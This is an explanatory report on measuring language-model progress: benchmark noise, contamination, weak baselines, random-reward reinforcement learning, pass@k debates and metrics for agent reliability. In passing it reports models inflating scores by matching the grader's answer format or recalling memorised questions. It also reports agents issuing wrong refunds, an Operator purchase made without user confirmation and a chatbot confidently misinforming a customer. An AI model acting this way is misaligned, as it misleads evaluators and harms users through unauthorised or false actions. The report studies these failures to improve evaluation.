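| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning on code, 7 billion weights | About 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning on code, 32 billion weights | 0.5 or less |

Three runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the 4.4 points is 2.3 to 27.7, and the same calculation for a measured 0.6 points would give 0.3 to 3.8. The table still suggests that no single figure applies to all training, so a team has to repeat its own baseline before it interprets small gains.

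Fixing the random seed may not make training repeatable. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent that operates websites to correct one specific mistake at a time. For three such mistakes, they combined three separately collected sets of training data with eight seeds and measured how often the agent took the right action. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and repeating the test accounted for almost none. On the hardest correction, clicking a filter on a job-search site, the choice of training data accounted for 48%. Neither the data nor the seed explained most of the rest. When they trained one configuration twice, the agent took the right action 5% of the time after the first run and 86% after the second.

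Runs tended either to work or to fail, with about a 30% chance of failure, so an average describes the results poorly. Sahu and Pandey had earlier concluded from a score of 0 out of 14 that training could not correct this mistake at all, but they withdrew the claim after more runs. They calculate that with this much variation, comparing single runs would make a true 7.7-point improvement look like a decline 33% to 44% of the time. The risk is probably lower for ordinary benchmarks, because they average over many different tasks, whereas this agent learned a single action, in some experiments from only 7 to 14 examples.

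Retraining a large model several times to see how much its benchmark scores vary is usually too expensive, but the last checkpoints of a single run can show a team which benchmarks to distrust. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, each with 1 billion weights. Benchmarks whose scores varied most across these models also varied most across the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The checkpoints don't show how much scores would differ between two full training runs.

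### Giving every model the same preparation

A model may also beat a more capable one on a benchmark because its training included many questions in the same format. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions for a benchmark before testing it. The resulting score measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after preparation, instead of how well it does now.

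They tried this with 61 models of up to 14 billion weights on 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. Without the preparation, benchmarks often ranked the models differently. Agreement between two benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.52, meaning they put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. With the preparation, average tau rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

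This makes the method promising for choosing a checkpoint partway through pretraining, when the team will train the model further. It can't help decide whether a finished model is ready for release, because users get the model as it is. The study compared models of very different sizes, from 70 million weights upward, and the new rankings largely followed the amount of computing used in pretraining. Two checkpoints of the same size from similar runs would be much harder to rank. The method also needs practice data for each benchmark and access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. Most of the benchmarks in the study were multiple choice.

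It may be possible to rank base models with less compute by measuring their bits per byte on recent ordinary text before any fine-tuning. This predicted their ranking after fine-tuning fairly well, with an average tau of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 for models already trained to follow instructions.

### From small models to frontier training

The signal-to-noise results come from pretraining, mostly with short questions that have a known answer. The largest models today get much of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, and these results don't show that the same benchmarks or ratios would apply there. A lab can still use the definitions of signal and noise on its own runs. But if scores are rising quickly, the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores includes real progress as well as noise, so the lab should subtract the trend first.

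The best public evidence on whether small reinforcement learning runs predict large ones comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) on training, mainly on mathematics. Instead of a public benchmark, they set aside 1,000 of the training problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate R after an amount of computing C:

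R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Based on three independent runs of the same recipe, the margin of error on the ceiling was about 2 percentage points.

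The team would have chosen worse recipes if it had compared them only by their early scores. Training on fewer problems at a time and limiting the model to shorter answers both gave better scores at first but leveled off lower. Fitting a curve to the scores can show this before the run ends, but only for recipes that train stably.

In runs that used fewer problems at a time, the pass rate on questions held out from the training data kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. A team therefore needs both a large held-out set for a smooth curve and separate benchmarks to check that the gains carry over to other problems.

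Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work. There is little evidence on how repeatable training is for such agents, and the results are inconsistent. *MLToolBench* reports a standard deviation of about 1 point, while the runs by Sahu and Pandey either worked or failed.

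## Whether a higher reasoning score means better reasoning

A checkpoint can score higher on every repeat of a test, and after every retraining, without reasoning any better. The model may have seen the questions during training or learned to put its answer where the grader looks for it. A practical definition of better reasoning is solving more unseen problems with the same instructions, number of tokens and number of attempts. Each part of that definition rules out at least one other explanation for a higher score.

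### Other reasons for a higher score

Five explanations come up repeatedly in disputes over published gains:

| Explanation | Why the score rises | Test that separates it from better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contained the questions or answers | Give both checkpoints problems written after the developers collected the data, and see if the gain disappears |
| Answer format | The model learns to present answers the way the grader expects | Regrade both checkpoints' saved answers with a more tolerant grader, or show both models examples of the format |
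| Weak baseline | The team tested the old model with a poor prompt or settings | Rerun the old model with its best settings in the same setup |
| Longer answers | The model uses more tokens on each problem | Compare the checkpoints at equal numbers of tokens |
| Better selection | The model more often produces a solution it could already find occasionally | Give both checkpoints hundreds of attempts per problem, and see if the gap closes |

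More than one of these can apply to the same gain. The last two are also improvements of a kind, since users benefit from getting the right answer on the first attempt even if the old model might have found it on the fiftieth. They matter to a developer deciding what to train next, because a method that only selects among existing solutions will eventually run out of them.

### What remained of published gains

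Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked how many published gains hold up in a fair comparison. They first measured how much the same model's score changes with the random seed, the temperature, the cutoff for improbable tokens (top-p), the computing cluster, the testing software, the output limit and the prompt format. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on MATH-500 and two contests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems).

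AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so two lucky answers look like a 6.7-point improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 random seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because random variation in the answers can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points on a test this small, and most of the standard deviations in their main results are 3 to 7 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the compute cluster moved them by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

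They then retested published models in a single setup, using the best settings for each. These are some of the averages over ten runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7% | 8.7% |
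| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |

Each model listed below a starting model was trained from it with reinforcement learning. The reported gains for Open-RS were 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks.

Oat-Zero and LIMR gained 7 and 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are harder, so a smaller gain would be normal. But if LIMR's odds of success had risen by the same factor as in 2024, its score would have gone from 8.7% to about 14%, and it was 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit to familiar tests. They also count FastCuRL as an example, but it is a weaker one because it gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, more than twice the standard error from run-to-run variation.

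Supervised fine-tuning held up better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, beat its starting model by 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025. The comparison is uneven, though, because OpenThinker learned from the solutions of a far stronger model.

In the retest, scores also fell when the researchers lowered the output limit. The original papers had used very different limits, from 3,000 tokens for Oat-Zero to 32,768 for most others. A checkpoint that has learned to write longer solutions will benefit from a higher limit. But longer answers were more often wrong, even when they ended well below the limit, perhaps because harder problems lead to longer answers. A team can separate the two effects by testing both checkpoints at several limits and plotting the scores against the tokens used.

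Industry-wide trends are ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures when reasoning models arrived, and that these models improved two to three times as fast as others. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more tokens per answer at about the same time, so the trend can't show how much each contributed. The three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It uses unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five submissions and no outside tools.

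### Weak baselines and misread answers

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning reported for models before training. They compared these scores with the official results for the same models or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting scores were far too low. Some trained models even scored lower than the untrained model does with a suitable prompt, the recommended temperature and a long enough output limit.

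One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning used random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Against that higher baseline, random rewards would have added only about 6 points and correct rewards about 14.

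This subtraction mixes numbers from two setups, and a better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the training and measured the starting model in several ways. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it had before training when tested without its official chat template, the standard markers that frame a conversation. A blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training.

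A model can also gain points just by learning to write 1/2 instead of 0.5, because some graders reject correct answers that are formatted differently from the key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use in reinforcement learning. In one of those studies, four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. In another, a grader rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

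Regrading saved answers shows how much of a gain is due to format, without new runs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accepted a response if any boxed expression in it matched the key. This raised the untrained model's score on every benchmark they used, so they attribute part of the benefit of short training runs to better presentation. However, under this rule a model that boxes several guesses has several chances to be right.

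### Random rewards and remembered questions

Wu and colleagues argue that contamination explains why random rewards help. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could supply the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

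In one example, the prompt was only the first 40% of the problem: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Based on the AIME figures, LIMR and Oat-Zero, which came from the same Qwen mathematics model, may also have improved on the 2024 contest partly because that model had already seen some of its problems.

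To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, which no training data could have contained. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, and it eventually outscored the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The comparison with MATH-500 isn't exact, because the arithmetic rewards gave partial credit for close answers and the arithmetic problems test a narrower skill.

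Other researchers put more weight on the training algorithm, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. A token that starts at 50% reaches that limit at 60%, but one that starts at 85% never reaches it, because its limit would be 102%. Behavior that is already likely can therefore become more likely even when the rewards carry no information. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of reasoning in code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90% under random rewards. But Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, proposes that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that can earn a reward by accident.

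An experiment shows that contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, on newly generated arithmetic. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun to learn from more carefully selected data. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. With answers from the later checkpoint, the average gain was 13.7 points for the later checkpoint and 2.9 for the earlier one. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6.

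The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but it was one of 16 runs whose average gain was 4.5 points. The averages are better evidence, and they show that random rewards can bring out skills a model already has, even on clean problems. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still listed the cause of these gains as an open question.

Whatever the cause, a team can measure its effect by training another copy of the model with random rewards. In the original experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by just 7.7 points, and only that difference came from the rewards being correct. The control matters for much of the published research because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

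The same experiments show that checkpoints with equal scores before reinforcement learning can differ widely after it. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the synthetic arithmetic, but after the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. As with fine-tuning models before a test, a short trial of the next training stage may be a better guide to which checkpoint to keep.

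### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A gain can pass all the tests so far and still come from the model selecting better among solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They measured what a model can solve at all with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

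The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar on programming and on mathematics with images.

The two curves can cross because training can raise the odds of success on some problems and lower them on others. Suppose a starting model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, and training raises it to 60% on half of them and lowers it to zero on the rest. The single-attempt score triples from 10% to 30%. But with ten attempts, the starting model solves 65% of the problems and the trained one only 50%.

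With many attempts, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The starting model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and five of six in AIME 2024. Even at a higher temperature, which made its answers more varied, the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts. Training on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

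One paper concludes that current reinforcement learning doesn't add new ways of reasoning. The trained model's solutions were also ones the starting model was likely to write, but that check covered only two problems.

Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion. In their experiments, the training algorithm makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on it can't noticeably raise pass@256. That training does make the model favor a few familiar solutions and, as a side effect, makes other problems harder to solve. The researchers tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so pass@256 didn't show the gain.

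Luck accounts for some of these changes. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. It could then succeed at least once in the next 256 without having learned anything. A second experiment is less affected by luck because it compared the total number of problems solved. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Since every attempt was wrong, the algorithm could only make those wrong answers less likely, which made other answers more likely.

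They then built a method that concentrates training on such problems. These are the results on AIME 2025, whose questions Qwen could not complete from memory:

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Standard training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 16.0% | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| 16 | 26.4% | 26.3% | 32.0% |
| 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The benchmark in the last row has 30 problems, so the scores amount to 16, 14 and 19 solved. Standard training lowered scores on all four benchmarks, which makes the loss convincing. The gain under modified training is less convincing because it was 0.4 points or less on the other three benchmarks, where modified training mostly just prevented losses.

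*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that the losses occur on problems the starting model rarely solves. The paper says its remedy protects existing solutions but doesn't discover new ones.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. They call this a new ability because, before training, the model would usually fail 128 attempts in a row. Yet with 1,024 attempts, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so the problem would probably count as already solvable under the test used by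 Yue and colleagues.

To test the idea, models were trained on single steps in four artificial algebraic systems and then given problems with two to five steps. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the longer problems well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. An increase from 0.24% to 17% is a large improvement for a user, whatever it is called.

Evidence from inside the models is suggestive but indirect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. The paper interprets them as newly built reasoning behavior. However, a feature can become active without enabling the model to solve any new problem, so this evidence can't replace a test that gives the model many attempts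 at each problem.

The dispute is narrower than it was in 2025. According to the 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the current consensus is that reinforcement learning improves selection where the starting model already succeeds, and may add abilities near the limit of what that model can do. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights on problems with a single checkable answer, so they don't show what much larger training runs, or training on long agent tasks, would add.

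A team comparing checkpoints has reason to look beyond pass@1. In one run by Chen and colleagues, average pass@1 on two benchmarks barely moved between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at the fifth pass would have kept a model that solves more problems within 256 attempts. Making 256 attempts at each of 500 tasks would take 128,000 runs, so a team would probably check pass@256 only for its main candidates and on a sample of tasks.

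### Questions the model has not seen

New contest problems are the simplest protection against contamination. The AIME 2025 results above were informative because the contest took place after the Qwen models came out, but the training data of a 2026 model may include the 2025 problems and their solutions. Contests also have few problems, and their difficulty changes from year to year, so a team should compare both checkpoints on the new contest rather than compare one checkpoint's score on it with that checkpoint's score on an older contest.

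Testers can get a larger supply of problems by altering old ones. If a tester changes 2²⁴ to 2³⁶ in the question that Qwen had memorized, the correct answer changes from 7 to 8, and a model that repeats the stored answer gets it wrong. An alteration can also make a problem harder, so the useful measure is how much the gap between two checkpoints changes from the original problems to the altered ones. Suppose the old checkpoint falls from 60% on the original problems to 57% on the altered ones, and the new checkpoint falls from 66% to 58%. The old checkpoint may have lost three points because the altered problems are harder. But the gap has shrunk from six points to one, which suggests that most of the new checkpoint's gain depended on the original questions.

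Programs that generate problems from scratch, like the arithmetic generator, can produce as many as a test needs. But these problems usually test a narrow skill, so a higher score on them is weak evidence that a model has improved at problems that require a new idea.

Contamination can distort a comparison even between two checkpoints trained from the same starting point. Both may have seen the test questions in pretraining, but further training can make one better at recalling the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this happens when Qwen models train on random or incorrect rewards.

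A private test keeps its questions off the internet, but an outside evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers to test a proprietary model. Contracts and a promise not to record the questions reduce the risk of a leak but don't prove that none occurred. Otherwise, the developer would have to give the evaluator the model's weights, which are valuable trade secrets.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a way around this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test run inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a cloud computer. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions. Cryptographic checks confirm that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions.

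OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that OpenMined's software managed the submission, approval and running of each side's confidential material in the pilot. AVERI, an evaluation organization, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model using its own prompts. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried the software in 2024, but only with public material, including the old model GPT-2.

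Both announcements describe the procedure but give no scores, so the pilot shows that such a test is feasible, not that earlier scores were too high. The method prevents leaks during the test, but it doesn't prevent the evaluator from using a question from a web page that was already in the training data. Google DeepMind also couldn't see the model's responses, so only the evaluator could check for the kinds of crashes, faulty tasks and grading errors that distort agent scores.

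### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of previously open mathematical problems. This is the strongest evidence that the gains in reasoning are real, because there were no known solutions that could have leaked into the training data. A proof checker such as Lean also verifies every logical step, so the result can't be due to a lucky final number or a lenient grader.

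The checker can't verify that the formal statement expresses the problem people meant to solve. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that found thousands of faults, including statements that were trivially true and statements that were impossible to prove. Someone who understands the problem has to compare the formal version with the original. Mathematicians can do this very carefully for a single famous problem.

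Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picked tokens at random would find a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. In the dispute about selection, it therefore matters little that an earlier model could in principle have written one of these proofs, unless it could have done so with a realistic amount of computing.

Yet these proofs can't show which of two checkpoints reasons better. A published proof usually doesn't include the number of failed attempts, so a system that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts gets the same credit as one that solves it every time. The result also depends on the scaffold, the computing budget and any help from people, which may all differ between proofs. Once a proof is published, later checkpoints can learn it from their training data, so the problem is no longer a fair test.

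Even under identical conditions, two checkpoints given the same open problems would probably both fail nearly all of them. If one proved a single theorem that the other couldn't, that could easily be luck. By the coin-toss test used earlier, one checkpoint would have to prove at least six theorems that the other missed, and miss none that the other proved, before luck became an unlikely explanation.

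## Measuring how reliable an agent is

To decide how to measure an agent's reliability, Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial control systems. These industries use different methods and tolerate different risks, but the same four concerns recur in all of them. The researchers turned these concerns into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

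| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Faults, environment, prompt |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad are the results? | Compliance, harm severity |

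Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition is hard to apply to agents because nobody can list in advance all the requests and web pages an agent will meet. An agent can also reach the right result by breaking a rule, which may or may not count as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore present their metrics as a substitute until the field agrees on these terms. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

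### Consistency and robustness

To measure outcome consistency, the tester runs every task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, its success rate p is 0.8 and the task's score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give 0.04, and five give 1. Five failures also give 1, because the metric measures only whether the results agree.

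The formula gives scores that are too high on average when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score zero, but by chance it averages 0.2 over five runs and 0.5 over two. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable unless the tester corrects them. With K runs per task, the corrected score is (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), so a score of 0.36 over five runs becomes 0.2.

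Two metrics compare the actions an agent takes when it repeats a task. Suppose a coding agent searches, edits and tests in one run, and edits, searches and tests in another. The first metric compares the mix of actions, which is identical in both runs, so the agent scores 1. The second compares their order. The tester counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. This example needs two changes in a sequence of three actions, so the agent scores 0.33. The order matters to an auditor who has to check how the agent reached its result, but a team whose agent does creative work can leave out both metrics.

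The last consistency metric covers resources such as money, time and calls to outside services. The score is e^(−v), where v is the average, across resources, of each resource's standard deviation divided by its mean. A v of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61.

The three robustness metrics share one formula:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions/normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that drops from 50% to 45% under changed conditions scores 0.9. These conditions can be faults in the agent's tools, different data formats or a reworded request. Because the score can't exceed 1, lucky gains under the changed conditions don't offset unlucky losses, so random variation lowers the average score slightly.

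### Confidence that matches results

An agent that makes mistakes is easier to use if it signals when it may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline refused to give him the discount, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

The predictability metrics need a confidence level c for every attempt and an outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For calibration, the tester sorts the attempts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

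calibration = 1 − sum over bins of (share of attempts in the bin) × |success rate − average confidence|

A perfectly calibrated agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Calibration doesn't show whether the agent can tell its good answers from its bad ones, which is what discrimination measures:

discrimination = share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence

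The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The two refund agents from the first section, which both succeed 60% of the time, show how the metrics differ. Suppose agent A reports 100% confidence on the six kinds of request it always handles correctly and 0% on the four it always gets wrong, while agent B can't tell which of its attempts will fail.

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B, always 60% confident | Agent B, always 90% confident |
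|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency, five runs | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Calibration | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Discrimination (ties count half) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 1 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Agent B can have perfect calibration by always reporting its average success rate, but this wouldn't help a company decide which refunds to check.

### Broken rules and harm

For safety, a language model reads each trajectory and looks for violations of a fixed list of rules, such as refunding only the correct amount. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity covers only the tasks with one. Each of these gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst violation, and the metric is 1 minus the average weight. The two combine into a severity-weighted score:

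safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average weight of violations. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, with eight minor violations and two severe ones. Compliance is 0.90, harm severity is 0.60 and safety is 0.96. If a new version eliminates the eight minor violations, safety rises to 0.98, but the harm severity score falls to 0 because only severe cases remain, so a team should never read that score alone.

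The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that deletes a live database once in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits four trivial violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It also adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory.

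Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed several well-known failures before release, including a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. They didn't run the metrics on the systems involved, so this claim is plausible but untested.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

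The team varied the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five versions that imitated hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The environment's formats changed, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM." Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, usually a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit error. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged the safety violations.

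Consistency was low for all the models. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, and their resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

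Rewording hurt some models' performance more than faults or changed formats did (see the earlier section), but the fault test was probably too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about one fault in ten would survive all three retries, so the agent would encounter a fault on about 2% of its calls instead of 20%.

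Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Recent models' confidence therefore matches their overall success rate more closely, but it does not always distinguish the tasks they complete from the ones they fail. Faulty tasks can distort these metrics too. On the full set of 50 airline tasks, agents looked more overconfident because wrong answer keys sometimes marked correct, confident agents as having failed.

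The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and severe violations were rare.

### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. The improvement in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. In a blog post, *New Paper*, they say their findings are tentative but could help explain why agents have affected the economy only gradually.

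The comparison depends on how the reliability score behaves when accuracy is low. An agent that fails every task is fully consistent, and if it reports zero confidence, its predictability is perfect too. This matters for real agents as well as imaginary ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, lists these scores for the agents in 12th to 15th place:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Overall reliability |
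|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.2% | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 27.9% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The agent with 16.7% accuracy has the highest outcome consistency of the four, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. It is also more robust than the agent with 52.8%, perhaps because it has fewer successes to lose. Its overall reliability is only 0.04 lower, although it solves less than a third as many tasks. A chart of overall reliability over time would look fairly flat even if agents had become much more useful. Consistent failure could also explain part of the smaller models' advantage in consistency.

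For an agent with the same chance of success on every task, outcome consistency falls as accuracy rises from 0 to 50%, then rises. Progress on hard tasks can therefore look like a loss of reliability. A fairer comparison would use agents with similar accuracy, or count only the tasks an agent solves at least once. The second approach is also biased, because it would count a task solved by luck in one run of five as inconsistent.

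The small number of τ-bench tasks adds uncertainty. If the consistency scores of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is typical for a mixture of steady and unsteady tasks, the standard error over 26 tasks is about 0.08. The 95% interval then extends about 0.15 in each direction, more than most gaps in the table. More runs would not narrow the interval much. For GAIA's 165 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.03.

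Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and they acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex. They also say that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures some need for their best accuracy. But in the coding experiments described earlier, a temperature of zero didn't make scores steadier.

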